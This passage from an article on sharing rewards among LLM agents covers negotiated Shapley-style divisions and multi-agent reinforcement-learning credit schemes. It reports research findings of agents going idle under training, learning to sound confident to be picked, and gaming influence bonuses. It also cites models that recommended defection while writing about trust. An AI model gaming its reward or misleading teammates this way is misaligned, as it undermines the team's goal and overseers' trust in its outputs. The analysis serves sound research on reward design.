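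On boards where the players needed each other, the plain-language contract did worse than no contract. Both players finished in 46% of those games, against 61% without a contract and 79% with a contract that listed specific tiles. Each type of contract covered about 2.6 of the four tiles the players needed between them per game, but players with a plain-language contract made only half as many further arrangements to cover the rest. When they declined to trade, they cited the existing agreement 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with listed tiles. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on the agreement. Having to approve an explicit list may have made the gaps easier to notice.

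### What enforcement has to observe

The simplest way to protect the coder from the planner is to have a platform hold the money. The platform collects 12 from the customer and pays 6 to each agent. For a fixed split, the only information it needs is whether the customer has paid and which accounts belong to the agents. If the shares depend on contributions, it also needs a way to measure them, and if the contract includes fines, it needs deposits. The agents must also be able to trust the platform not to keep the money. The platform should not profit when the team fails, because it would then have a reason to cause the failure, as would an outsider who receives a group penalty.

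Code can make the payment without anyone having to decide whether to honour the agreement. It needs control of the money and a condition it can check. It can check whether a program has passed an agreed set of tests, but not whether a reviewer read the program carefully. Code also follows the contract as written, including any mistakes, so it is sensible to have the parties approve any contract that begins as a conversation. In CT-Bench, a model translated the players' conversation into the list of tiles, and both players had to approve the list before it took effect.

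Some proposals put this code on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses programs on such a ledger to assign tasks and update an agent's reputation after each task it finishes. The new reputation is a weighted average of the old one and a score for the task. The ledger guarantees that the code applies this formula, but the score comes from outside the ledger, which cannot verify it.

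In Qi and colleagues' simulation of 20 agents over 50 rounds, the task success rate rose from 80% to 94%. A formula based on each agent's skills and workload determined whether a task succeeded, so no agent could choose to work less. The simulation therefore tested how well the system matched agents to tasks and provides no evidence that the rewards would prevent free-riding.

A judge model can apply terms that are too vague for code, such as a promise to review the program "thoroughly", but it needs to see the agreement and a reliable record of what the agents did. Wyse and colleagues checked 1,155 moves that the judge in CT-Bench had approved and found three errors, all cases where it had confused a tile with a nearby one. This check could not find moves that the judge had wrongly refused, and deciding whether an agreement covers a tile is much easier than deciding whether a review was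 thorough.

Reputation can enforce the agreement without anyone holding the money, but it depends on future work. Suppose the coder will never work for the planner again if the planner keeps the 12, and after each project there is a probability δ of another. By cheating, the planner gains 6 now but loses its 6 from every later project, an expected loss of 6δ/(1 − δ). This loss is at least as large as the gain if δ is at least one half, so the planner should then keep its word. At δ = 0.8, the expected loss is 24.

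For this to work with new partners, they must be able to see what the planner did before and why, since withholding payment is justified when nobody delivered the work. They must also be able to recognise the planner. If its owner can relaunch it under a new name and find another coder, the expected loss disappears. The record should therefore be tied to the owner rather than the agent.

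## Letting agents negotiate the division after the task

Wyse and colleagues had agents negotiate transfers before the game. Agents can instead settle their shares after the task, once they know what each of them did. The most fully developed example is Shapley-Coop, which Hua and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It is a set of prompts for language-model agents that each pursue their own reward. The agents bargain over who will do what during the task, and then over how to divide the total reward afterwards.

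### How the bargaining works

The agents send messages to announce an intended action, to propose transferring a stated amount, or to agree, disagree or make a counter-proposal. They give a reason with each proposal and each reply.

Nobody can measure contributions while the task is under way, so at this stage agents are prompted only for rough judgements. An agent guesses what the whole team will earn, then labels its planned action as helpful or harmful to the others, without putting a number on the effect. The agent asks for a payment if the action helps them and offers compensation if it harms them.

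After the task, each agent goes through four steps:

1. Add up the reward that the team earned over the whole task.
2. Estimate its own contribution by comparing that total with what the team would have earned without it.
3. Compute a fair share, which is meant to be its Shapley value.
4. Use that share to propose a division, and accept, reject or amend the others' proposals.

The agents do all this in their written reasoning, and nobody reruns the task with an agent missing. Step 2 therefore relies on the kind of prediction that Lu and colleagues found unreliable. Each agent also makes this estimate for itself and gains from a high figure. A neutral model that reads the record, as in Jiang and colleagues' method, would at least give all the agents the same starting point.

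### The escape room

The simplest of the three experiments is a game for two agents. One can pull a lever at a cost of 1, which opens a door and lets the other escape and gain 10. Without a transfer, the first agent has no reason to pull the lever, and both get nothing. If the escaping agent pays the other an amount t, their payoffs are

t − 1 for the agent at the lever, and

10 − t for the agent that escapes.

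Both agents gain from any transfer between 1 and 10, so they would cooperate at many different transfers. Only a transfer of 5.5 is fair by the Shapley value, because the agents earn 9 together and nothing apart, so each should end up with 4.5.

Hua and colleagues compared four configurations, all running DeepSeek-V3, now an old model.

| Configuration | Reasoning about who helps whom | Four steps afterwards | Result |
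|---|---|---|---|
| No negotiation | No | No | Consistently failed to cooperate |
| Plain negotiation | No | No | Cooperated occasionally |
| During-task reasoning | Yes | No | Cooperated, but often divided the gain unfairly |
| Full workflow | Yes | Yes | Cooperated and divided the gain roughly by contribution |

The third configuration matters most for judging post-task redistribution, because its agents already cooperated without the four steps. Adding the steps mainly made the division fairer. Without them, the first agent to reach an agreement could take much more than its share.

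The order of events helps explain this. Before anyone pulls the lever, the agent beside it can refuse to, so the other agent has a reason to offer it more than 1. Once the door is open, the hold-up problem returns, because Shapley-Coop has no binding agreement and relies on prompts that ask for a fair price. Models may avoid such arrangements. Malenfant cites experiments from 2025 in which models acting as employers preferred enforceable incentive contracts to contracts based on trust.

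### A mistake in the formula

The June 2025 version of *Shapley-Coop* prints the wrong formula for step 3 (its equation 9). In the notation used earlier, it amounts to

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(N) − v(N without i)].

The correct formula compares each group S with and without agent i, so the second bracket changes from one group to the next. In this version, the second bracket is always the full team's reward minus the reward without agent i. Because the weights in the first bracket add up to 1, the result is that same difference, which is agent i's leave-one-out contribution. Shares calculated this way need not add up to the team's reward.

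In the escape room, an agent can join either an empty room or the other agent, and each case has a weight of one half. The agent adds 0 in the first case and 9 in the second, so its Shapley value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 9 = 4.5. The printed formula instead gives ½ × 9 + ½ × 9 = 9, so two agents using it would together claim 18 when they had earned only 9.

The mistake probably had little effect on the experiments, because the models estimated their shares in words and then negotiated percentages of a fixed total. It would matter to a designer who turned the formula into code. The NeurIPS slides correctly describe step 3 as an average over all coalitions, but step 2 still includes only one comparison, which isn't enough to compute that average. In the conference abstract, Hua and colleagues call the method "Shapley-inspired reasoning", which better describes what the agents do.

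### The raid battle

In the second experiment, four heroes have ten turns to defeat a boss with 2,000, 2,500 or 3,000 health points, depending on the level. On each turn, a hero can throw a fireball, which does 100 to 150 points of damage on average, or heal the most injured hero by 150 to 200 points. A hero can also taunt the boss to draw its next attack. If nobody taunts, the boss attacks the two weakest heroes.

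A fireball earns its hero 2 points, while healing or taunting earns only 0.5. If the heroes win, the team also receives

100 × (proportion of heroes alive) × (proportion of turns left).

A team that wins on turn seven without losing anyone gets 30 points. A hero gives up 1.5 points each time it taunts instead of throwing a fireball. If the team reward is split equally, winning a turn earlier with everyone alive adds 2.5 points to each hero's share, so a taunt that saves a turn is worth making, although each hero gains more if a teammate makes it.

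Hua and colleagues report each hero's damage, healing and taunting in three battles at each level. The table shows the totals and counts a battle as won if the total damage reached the boss's health.

| Boss's health | Wins, plain negotiation | Wins, full workflow | Average damage, plain | Average damage, full | Taunts, plain | Taunts, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1,369 | 2,070 | 1 | 17 |
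| 2,500 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1,587 | 2,553 | 2 | 21 |
| 3,000 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1,818 | 3,060 | 9 | 24 |

This is a big improvement, even for so few battles. Heroes with the full workflow took turns protecting one another, while those with plain negotiation mostly attacked and then had to spend turns healing. But the full workflow adds reasoning both during and after the battle, and the published figures don't include results for heroes with only the reasoning during battle. The heroes may have protected one another more because they expected a fair division later, or because they had agreed on a better plan.

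The comparison of shares does include the during-task reasoning alone, under which the hero that taunted most received 4.5 percentage points less than its expected share at the first level and 6.3 points less at the second. The next table gives the average error across the four heroes, based on their mean shares over three battles. The equal-shares column shows what the error would have been if every hero had received 25%.

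| Boss's health | Equal shares | During-task reasoning | Full workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 2,500 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 3,000 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The four steps reduced the error at every level, but at the second level they barely did better than equal shares, which require no negotiation.

These "expected" shares match each hero's proportion of the team's damage and healing, with 300 points added for each taunt, so they are also not Shapley values. In the first battle at the hardest level, for example, one hero did 996 points of damage and taunted twice. That makes 1,596 of the team's 5,904 points, or 27.03%, which is exactly its expected share. Because this method counts activity, it gives a hero the same credit for a heal that saves the team as for one that makes no difference. The example prompt also told the heroes to base their shares on damage, healing,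 taunting and leadership. The low errors therefore show that the agents could roughly add up what the prompt had told them to count, not that they could estimate what the team would have earned without one of its members.

Hua and colleagues also varied the number of negotiation rounds, and conclude that more rounds bring the shares gradually closer to the right ones. The average error was 2.5 percentage points with one round, 2.5 with two and 0.5 with three, so all of the improvement came with the third round. These figures appear to come from a single battle, and more battles would be needed to tell whether the improvement was luck.

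### The software team

The third experiment used ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents have job titles. Six agents built a body-mass calculator and a painting program, then negotiated their shares of the reward. The researchers compared the negotiated shares with a benchmark based on each agent's proportion of the code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. The benchmark is a range because the weights are uncertain. Code, for example, counts for 27% to 40% and decisions for 15% to 35%.

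| Role | Calculator: share (%) | Calculator: benchmark | Painting program: share (%) | Painting program: benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 15 | 7.5–17.5 | 5 | 4.3–10.0 |
| Counsellor | 3 | 2.1–6.4 | 5 | 1.3–3.8 |
| Product chief | 20 | 5.4–14.4 | 20 | 5.9–16.3 |
| Technology chief | 25 | 5.0–11.7 | 10 | 8.6–20.0 |
| Programmer | 25 | 30.9–47.1 | 35 | 26.4–39.1 |
| Code reviewer | 12 | 11.1–17.9 | 25 | 15.6–25.9 |

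The technology chief's share of the reward for the calculator was the furthest outside its range, at 13.3 percentage points above the top. That agent made two of the team's six decisions but received as much as the programmer, which wrote 45 of the 52 lines of code and made half of the bug fixes.

Hua and colleagues describe the gaps as minor for most roles. Seven of the twelve negotiated shares fall within their ranges, but some of the ranges are wide. For the calculator, the negotiated shares miss their ranges by a total of about 25 points, and equal shares would miss by about 32. For the painting program, the totals are 5 and about 30. Negotiation clearly did better than equal shares on the painting program, but each result comes from one negotiation, and the experiment had no comparison group.

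The benchmark is debatable because it also counts activity, and one good technical decision can be worth more than many lines of code. But that seems unlikely to justify the technology chief's 25%, since a body-mass calculator needs very little technical planning.

### Persuasion and job titles

In the negotiation over the painting program, for example, the programmer claimed up to 40% of the reward, the product chief 25%, the chief executive 20% and the technology chief 15%. Those four claims add up to as much as 100%, which would leave nothing for the counsellor or the code reviewer, and the code reviewer claimed nearly as much as the programmer.

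The agents mostly argued that they were indispensable. The programmer said, "Without me, no app exists." The chief executive said the project could not have started without its approval, and the technology chief said its choice of tools had made everything else possible. These are leave-one-out arguments, and all three can be true at once. They cannot determine each agent's share, for the same reason that equation 9 can't.

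Job titles seem to have influenced the result mainly by giving each agent an argument to make. The product chief argued that documentation had long-term value for users and ended up with 20%, more than its benchmark share. The chief executive also claimed 20%, but rank alone was not enough to secure it, and it settled for 5% after the others objected. By comparison, Okada and colleagues' agents had no job titles and nothing to gain from their ratings, and they rated their own responsibility at the midpoint of the scale in 74% of trials.

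A researcher could separate the effect of an agent's title from the effect of its work by swapping the titles and leaving the record of who did what unchanged. The two effects can't be separated using *ShapleyCoop*'s transcripts, because agents with different titles also did different work and argued in different styles. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, warns of a similar problem with its own results. Its prompts differed by role, so the shares that buyers and sellers negotiated reflect those prompts and may not reveal a bias in the models.

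Opening claims may matter as much as arguments. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that final agreements between language models depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on what the terms were worth to each side. The models understood their partners' preferences but did not reliably use this to get better deals. When the researchers made them state what they wanted in return for each concession, their messages looked more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient. Requiring a reason with every proposal, as Shapley-Coop does, may likewise improve the agents' messages more than the division they agree on.

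Reasoning models may be less swayed by an opening claim. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) found that opening prices had less influence on a reasoning model in simulated sales. A designer could also have every agent submit its estimate before seeing anyone else's, so no single claim sets the starting point.

### What newer models do with a known gain

The follow-up work of 2026 tests parts of this process. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had ten models, including several current ones, bargain over a price. The game has the same structure as the escape room. A seller has a cost, a buyer has a value, and any price between the two benefits both. The researchers scored each outcome as

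4 × (seller's gain) × (buyer's gain) / (total gain)².

An equal division scores 1 and a failure to agree scores 0. In the escape room, a transfer of 5.5 would score 1. A transfer of 9.5 would leave the agents with 8.5 and 0.5, and would score 0.21.

Each model bargained with a copy of itself. In one condition, the agents knew only whether a mutually beneficial price existed. In another, both knew the exact cost and value. With up to six messages, exact information raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83, but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17 and GPT-5.1's from 0.77 to 0.57. With exact information, Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.1 proposed more balanced prices but ended up with less balanced outcomes.

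Even a perfect estimate of everyone's contribution might not lead to a fair division, because an agent can also use it to work out how much to demand. Erdogan and colleagues told their agents to maximise their own gains, whereas Shapley-Coop's prompts ask for a fair price, so the same models might divide the gain more evenly under Shapley-Coop. Running both prompts on the same game would show how much of the fairness comes from the instruction to be fair.

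Eslami adapts Shapley-Coop's idea by estimating agents' contributions before the task to decide which ones to use. In a simulation of eight agents, a rule that added agents as long as each was worth more than its cost used two on average. The rule achieved 99.5% of the best possible gain, compared with 38.8% when all eight took part. The simulation involved no language models or negotiation, so it doesn't test whether agents cooperate more when they expect a fair share.

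### Testing whether the later division raises cooperation

Shapley-Coop's experiments end with the division, so the division could affect the agents' work only if they anticipated it. Testing whether experiencing a fair division makes agents cooperate more would require the same agents to do several tasks together and remember how the earlier rewards were divided. Tewolde and colleagues' repeated games, in which agents have a short memory and the ending is uncertain, would be a good starting point.

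The experiment also needs control groups. Every group should use the same messages during the task, since these were enough to produce cooperation in the escape room. After each task, one group would negotiate shares by contribution, another would split the reward equally, and a third would let each agent keep what it had earned. In a fourth group, the experimenter would make transfers of similar size in random directions, to check whether receiving money is enough to change behaviour. Half the teams in each group would keep their memory of earlier tasks and half would lose it.

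The measure of success would be how much agents help others at a loss to themselves in the next task, before anyone divides its reward. If experiencing a fair division matters, help should increase most among agents that remember being rewarded according to their contribution. If it increases just as much among agents that have no memory of this, the wording of the prompt is a more likely cause.

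In a repeated escape room, two agents could take turns at the lever, which could confuse the results because it splits the reward evenly without a transfer. Each agent would lose 1 in one task and gain 10 in the next, for an average of 4.5, the same as with a transfer of 5.5 in every task. Mohamed and colleagues check for turn-taking in their own escape room by measuring whether the same agents always get out. An experimenter could do the same, or give each agent a fixed role.

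Other agents cooperate regardless of the circumstances. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested models in a game where group members must together pay enough to avoid a loss. Once the outcome was settled, further payments could not help anyone. GPT-5.6 Luna never paid after that point, but Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept paying in almost every game. Models that keep paying like this might look equally cooperative in all four groups, so an experimenter should screen for them first.

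Promises to cooperate are not a reliable measure either. *From Apology to Action* (2026) studied models that apologised and offered compensation after a round of a cooperation game. Some recommended the option that counted as defection while writing about mutual benefit and rebuilding trust. In other cases, an agent apologised and then cooperated, but its opponent defected. According to the paper, these examples do not establish that compensation caused an opponent to cooperate, which is the effect the control groups are meant to test.

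## Using the shares to train the agents

A developer can also use the shares to train the agents, which changes how they behave even if they don't know about the scheme. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs, a scoring rule rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

### One reward for the whole team

The simplest method gives every agent the team's final score. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small models to summarise Reddit posts, one writing a short summary and the other a longer one. The models wrote several pairs of summaries for each post. For each pair, both models received the same training signal, which was the pair's score minus the average score of all the pairs. The trained models scored 94.5% on a normalised scale, compared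 with 23.2% for untrained models dividing the work in the same way. But the score measured length, shared vocabulary and linking words rather than accuracy, so the result shows only that the models learned to coordinate.

Many researchers combine the team's score with other signals. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) classifies 84 selected works. Ten use only a shared reward, four use only individual rewards, and 15 use a mixture.

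The weakness of a shared reward is that each agent's reward depends partly on its teammates' luck. Suppose one agent sends an empty reply and its teammate solves the problem anyway. Training then makes both the empty reply and the solution more likely. When the teammate fails, training makes the empty reply less likely. If the reply makes no difference to the result, these changes cancel out over many attempts, so a shared reward doesn't favour idleness on average. But it doesn't discourage idleness either when the teammate can manage alone, and a small bias elsewhere in the algorithm can then lead the agent to do nothing.

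### How training produced lazy agents

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found such a bias in ReMA, a system for solving mathematics problems. One agent plans the solution and checks progress, and another does the calculations. They take turns, and the algorithm gives every turn the reward for the final result. A single model from the now old Qwen2.5 series plays both roles with different prompts. After training, the calculating agent often sent a blank reply or repeated what the planner had written, so the planner did almost all the work.

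The researchers measured each agent's influence by hiding each message from the model and recording how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents' messages had a substantial effect. During training, the calculating agent's influence fell almost to zero. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. Telling the agents to avoid trivial replies raised it only to 75.6%.

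Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a step that divides each conversation's training signal by its number of turns, T, to keep long conversations from dominating. If Z is the update a turn would otherwise produce, the actual update is

g = Z/T.

Suppose a conversation could continue in two ways that both solve the problem, one taking two turns in total and the other six. If Z is the same for both, the choice that leads to the shorter conversation gets three times the reinforcement. Blank replies and summaries tend to shorten conversations, and early in training the conversations with lazy agents had fewer turns.

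This explanation works only for conversations that score above average. Zhang and colleagues write that when both conversations do badly, the shorter one gets a smaller penalty, but their formula gives it a penalty three times as large. The bias should therefore favour short conversations on problems the team usually solves and discourage them on problems it usually fails.

This laziness isn't free-riding in the economists' sense, because the calculating agent had no costs to save. Promising it a larger share would not have helped. The researchers instead made three changes to the training, and call the result Dr. MAMR:

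1. They stopped dividing by the number of turns.
2. They added a bonus for influence, based on how much less likely the next message becomes when a given message is missing from the record. They averaged this over messages that express similar ideas, so that it depends less on the wording. (The published formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would give influential messages the lowest scores unless the bonus had a negative weight.)
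3. They let the calculating agent discard its earlier replies and start again. A restart earns 1 point if ignoring those replies makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and loses 1 point in the opposite cases.

The signal for each step is then

A = (outcome) + α·(influence) + β·(restart),

with all three terms standardised. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

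| Method | 7-billion-parameter model (%) | 14-billion-parameter model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One model, trained alone | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Team, untrained | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Team, shared reward (ReMA) | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Team, Dr. MAMR | 58.4 | 62.5 |

With a shared reward, the team did worse than one model trained alone, but with Dr. MAMR it did better. When the researchers put the division by T back, accuracy fell by 1.6 to 7.5 percentage points on the four benchmarks they checked. Removing the influence bonus instead lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 10 points, so correcting the division alone did not produce the full gain. Some of these benchmarks are small, and the 10-point drop, on AMC23, amounts to four questions.

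Rewarding influence is risky because a mistake stated confidently can change the next message as much as a correct step can. The bonus seems to work here because the reward still depends on the outcome too. By itself, the bonus would train agents to write messages that others follow, whether or not those messages are right.

### Scoring the team without one agent

CCPO, the method in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, instead rewards an agent's effect on the result. A Solver answers each question both with a Thinker's reasoning and alone, and the Thinker's credit is

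Δ = R(team) − R(Solver alone).

If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker gets 1 when the team is right but the Solver is wrong on its own, −1 when the reverse is true, and 0 when the Thinker's reasoning makes no difference to the score. The algorithm then rescales these credits and compares them across several attempts at the same question. The team would have no answer without the Solver, so the Solver's signal mixes the team's score with its own solo score. The team's score gets more weight if the Thinker has been helping.

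The researchers trained four pairs of small models and compared CCPO with a shared reward on up to five mathematics tests. CCPO did better in 13 of 18 comparisons. On MATH500, it scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher for all four pairs, but on AMC23 its results ranged from 15 points higher to 12.5 points lower. Each figure comes from a single run, and CCPO used more computation. Removing the Thinker from three of the trained teams lowered their MATH500 accuracy by only 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the Thinker made little contribution to measure.

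The Thinker's credit may also help little, because comparing attempts at the same question already cancels out the Solver's average solo score. Subtracting the solo score then mostly adds the luck of each solo attempt. Suppose the Solver alone is right half the time, and two different messages from the Thinker both lead to correct answers. If the solo attempt paired with the first message succeeds and the one paired with the second fails, the credits are 0 and 1. Training then favours the second message, although it did no better than the first.

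The same paper tests a method called SEPO, in which the agents rate themselves and each other. Both agents start with a score of 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, and the ratings adjust this by less than 0.2. A higher rating raises an agent's score after a success and lowers it after a failure, so an agent that overrates itself gets a lower score when the team fails. SEPO had mixed results compared with a shared reward.

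### Credit for a planner and its workers

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, applies a similar idea to larger teams. A planner divides a question into subtasks for workers, which search the web or run code, and one Qwen3-8B model plays every role. Each agent's reward is

0.9 × (team's success) + 0.9 × (agent's credit) + 0.1 × (quality of its tool calls).

A worker's credit is the fall in the team's score when its output is hidden, which is a leave-one-out contribution despite the "Shapley" in SHARP's name. The planner's credit is

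λ × (average of the workers' credits, counting negative ones as zero),

where λ sets how much the planner's credit counts.

Suppose the planner uses one worker, and that worker's search turns a wrong answer into a right one. The worker's credit is 1 and the planner's is λ. Adding a second worker that contributes nothing halves the workers' average credit, so the planner's credit falls to λ/2, which discourages pointless delegation. But if the second worker independently finds the same fact, both workers get zero credit, like the interchangeable coders, and so does the planner. This part of the reward therefore discourages backups and second checks, which only the term for the team's success can encourage.

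The researchers trained the team on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps, and tested it on MuSiQue and three other benchmarks.

| Method | MuSiQue (%) | Average of four benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained | 45.9 | 27.9 |
| Planner and workers, untrained | 38.2 | 26.3 |
| Planner and workers, shared reward (MATPO) | 47.0 | 30.8 |
| Planner and workers, SHARP | 50.8 | 32.6 |

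The abstract reports improvements of 23.66% over single-agent methods and 14.05% over multi-agent ones. These are relative gains over the averages of several competitors, including untrained ones. The gain over MATPO, the strongest competitor, was 1.75 percentage points. On MuSiQue it was 3.8 points, or about eight of the 200 test questions. Crediting only the planner raised the MuSiQue score from 47.0% to 47.6%, and crediting only the workers raised it to 48.0%, so most of the improvement appeared only when both were credited.

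Calculating every worker's credit nearly doubled the time for each training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. The trained team then used about 9% fewer tokens per question, which could make up for the slower training in a system that runs for a long time. Even after training, only 13% of the calls to workers improved the result, and 4.4% made it worse. The rest made no measurable difference, either because they were useless or because the team already had the information.

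### Spreading a final reward over agents and time

In a long task, an agent also needs to learn which of its actions mattered. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, divide the final reward R among both agents and time steps. Agent i's reward at step t is

rᵢ,ₜ = (agent i's share of step t) × (step t's share of the task) × R.

The steps' shares of the reward add up to 1, and so do the agents' shares of each step. For example, suppose a planner and a coder earn a reward of 12 over two steps. If the first step gets a third of the reward and the planner gets three quarters of that, the planner receives 3 and the coder 1. If the planner gets a quarter of the second step's 8, it receives 2 and the coder 6, which brings the total to 12.

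A neural network learns the shares from earlier episodes. It is trained to predict the total reward from each agent's observations and actions and from how the episode ended. Many different divisions give the same total, so predicting it doesn't determine the shares. The design therefore also includes a component meant to approximate each agent's Shapley value. The network also has to predict the agents' actions, which should help it learn how events are connected.

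Kapoor and colleagues tested TAR² on three football tasks and three battle simulations, using small networks and no language models. In all six tasks, agents trained with TAR² learned faster and reached higher rewards than those trained with an equal split or two earlier methods, AREL and STAS. In football, TAR² matched or beat hand-designed rewards that gave feedback at every step.

They also claim to prove that dividing the reward leaves the best strategies unchanged and only rescales each agent's updates. But the proof treats an agent's total share as a fixed factor, when it varies with what happens in the episode. Suppose a pass leads to a team reward of 10 and the network assigns 20% of it to the player, while a shot leads to a reward of 8 and the network assigns the player 70%. The player receives 2 for passing and 5.6 for shooting, so it learns to shoot, although the team does better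 when it passes. The paper's formal definition also adds the team's reward to each player's share, but the player still receives more for shooting (13.6) than for passing (12).

### Which signals keep the team's goal

In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) work out which signals avoid this problem. They focus on teams in which several agents answer the same question and a program called a router picks one answer to deliver, and only that answer receives a score. An obvious rule is to reward only the agent that wrote it.

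To see what goes wrong, suppose agent 2's answers are right 90% of the time and agent 1's are right 60% of the time. Agent 1 is equally accurate whether it writes cautiously or confidently, but the router picks its cautious answers 20% of the time and its confident ones 80% of the time.

| Agent 1's average signal | Cautious | Confident | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's score | 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.84 | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66 | −0.18 |
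| Score only when picked | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | +0.36 |
| Team's score minus agent 2's score alone | 0.84 − 0.9 = −0.06 | 0.66 − 0.9 = −0.24 | −0.18 |

If agent 1 earns a reward only when the router picks it, it learns to sound confident, and the team's accuracy falls from 84% to 66%. Its own reward rises by 0.36 while the team's falls by 0.18. The gap between these changes is 0.54, which equals the drop in agent 2's expected reward, from 0.72 to 0.18. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this gap, the bias, always equals the reward an agent takes from its competitors in this way. The bias disappears if the router ignores what the answers contain.

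The contribution signal in the last row changes by the same amount as the team's score, because agent 2's solo score doesn't depend on how agent 1 writes. In general, if G is the team's reward and B is any amount that doesn't depend on the agent's own output,

average of Ψ(G − B) = average of ΨG = ∇J.

Here Ψ is the change in the agent's weights that makes its output more likely, and ∇J is the direction that raises the team's average reward fastest. Subtracting B affects all of the agent's options equally, so it doesn't change which one is best. A contribution signal of this kind can therefore help only by making the updates less noisy, not by giving the agent a better goal than the shared reward.

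Some measures of contribution don't meet this condition. In a team of two, an agent's Shapley value is the average of what it could earn alone and what it adds to the other agent. If the developer calculates the solo part by removing the other agent, half of the training signal rewards performing well alone. SHARP's masking can also fail the condition, because it hides one agent's output but keeps what the other agents wrote in response. A worker could raise its credit by getting the others to rely on it, without improving the team's result.

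A contribution signal can also be noisier than the shared reward if the estimate is poor. Ben-Gal and Tong measured this with teams of small Llama models solving school mathematics problems. One estimate involved dividing by the router's probability of picking each answer. It was 1.9 times as noisy as the shared reward early in training and 15.4 times as noisy later, when the router was confident and some probabilities were tiny. A signal without this division was 0.73 times as noisy as the shared reward, but 1.92 times as noisy when the researchers also standardised the signals, as CCPO and SHARP do.

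### The nine-agent experiment

Reducing the noise in the reward made no clear difference to accuracy in teams of three agents. Over seven runs, accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with the shared reward and by 3.3 and 3.4 points with two different contribution signals. A shared reward should work less well in a larger team, because each agent's signal includes the luck of more teammates. Before training, one contribution signal was 0.41 times as noisy as the shared reward with three agents and 0.09 times as noisy with nine.

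Ben-Gal and Tong therefore trained 21 teams of nine. Each team had three untrained agents and three identical copies of each of two other agents. In each set of three copies, one learned from the shared reward, one from a reward it received only when picked, and one from its estimated contribution. The router picked answers at random, which removed the bias toward being picked and left only the differences in noise. The table gives the average change in accuracy in percentage points and, in brackets, the number of copies that ended more than 5 points worse than they began. The learning rate sets the size of each update.

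| Learning rate | Shared reward | Only when picked | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 (0 of 10) | +2.1 (0 of 10) | +4.6 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 (0 of 10) | +6.5 (0 of 10) | +4.9 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 (4 of 10) | +2.4 (1 of 10) | +8.3 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 (6 of 6) | −10.9 (3 of 6) | −7.5 (3 of 6) |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 (6 of 6) | −56.0 (6 of 6) | −49.7 (5 of 6) |

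The contribution copy beat the shared-reward copy in 24 of 30 comparisons at the three lowest learning rates, which the researchers had chosen in advance for the main test. It also did best at twice the learning rate. With each signal at its own best rate, training on the contribution signal gained 5.5 points more than training on the shared reward, although the uncertainty range is 0.1 to 20 points.

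The copy rewarded for its contribution beat the copy rewarded only when picked in 21 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance (p = 0.071). This doesn't show that rewarding only the picked agent is safe, because a useful router doesn't pick at random. In eight small simulated systems where Ben-Gal and Tong could calculate the updates exactly, rewarding only the picked agent always did worse than the shared reward.

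### What this predicts about free-riding

The effect of redistribution depends on what the agents train to maximise. If they all train on the team's total, a valid contribution signal helps them learn faster but leaves their goal unchanged. If each trains on its own payoff, the shares determine what it learns to pursue.

The four software agents from the discussion of hidden effort show the difference. Working costs each agent 4 and adds 12 to the customer's payment. The table gives one agent's signal when the other three work.

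| Training signal | If it works | If it shirks | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment minus everyone's costs | 48 − 16 = 32 | 36 − 12 = 24 | To work |
| Own contribution minus own cost | 12 − 4 = 8 | 0 | To work |
| Quarter of the payment minus own cost | 12 − 4 = 8 | 9 | To shirk |

The first two signals favour working by the same amount, 8, as Ben-Gal and Tong's result predicts. Holmström's theorem doesn't rule out either signal, because training signals don't have to add up to the customer's payment. The developer needs to know each agent's costs, but a developer that runs all the agents can measure their computing time.

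An agent that trains on the team's total has nothing to gain by free-riding. If it does little, the likely causes are noisy updates, a bias like the one in ReMA, or a teammate that can do the job alone. Raising its share won't help with any of these. Better training should fix the first two, and in the third case the team may not need the agent. Liu and colleagues make a similar assumption when they describe their agents as not self-interested.

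However, the agents keep a common goal only if the extra rewards are consistent with it. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, warn that badly chosen individual rewards can produce "parasitic strategies" even in a team with a shared task. For instance, an agent might hoard resources to raise its own score.

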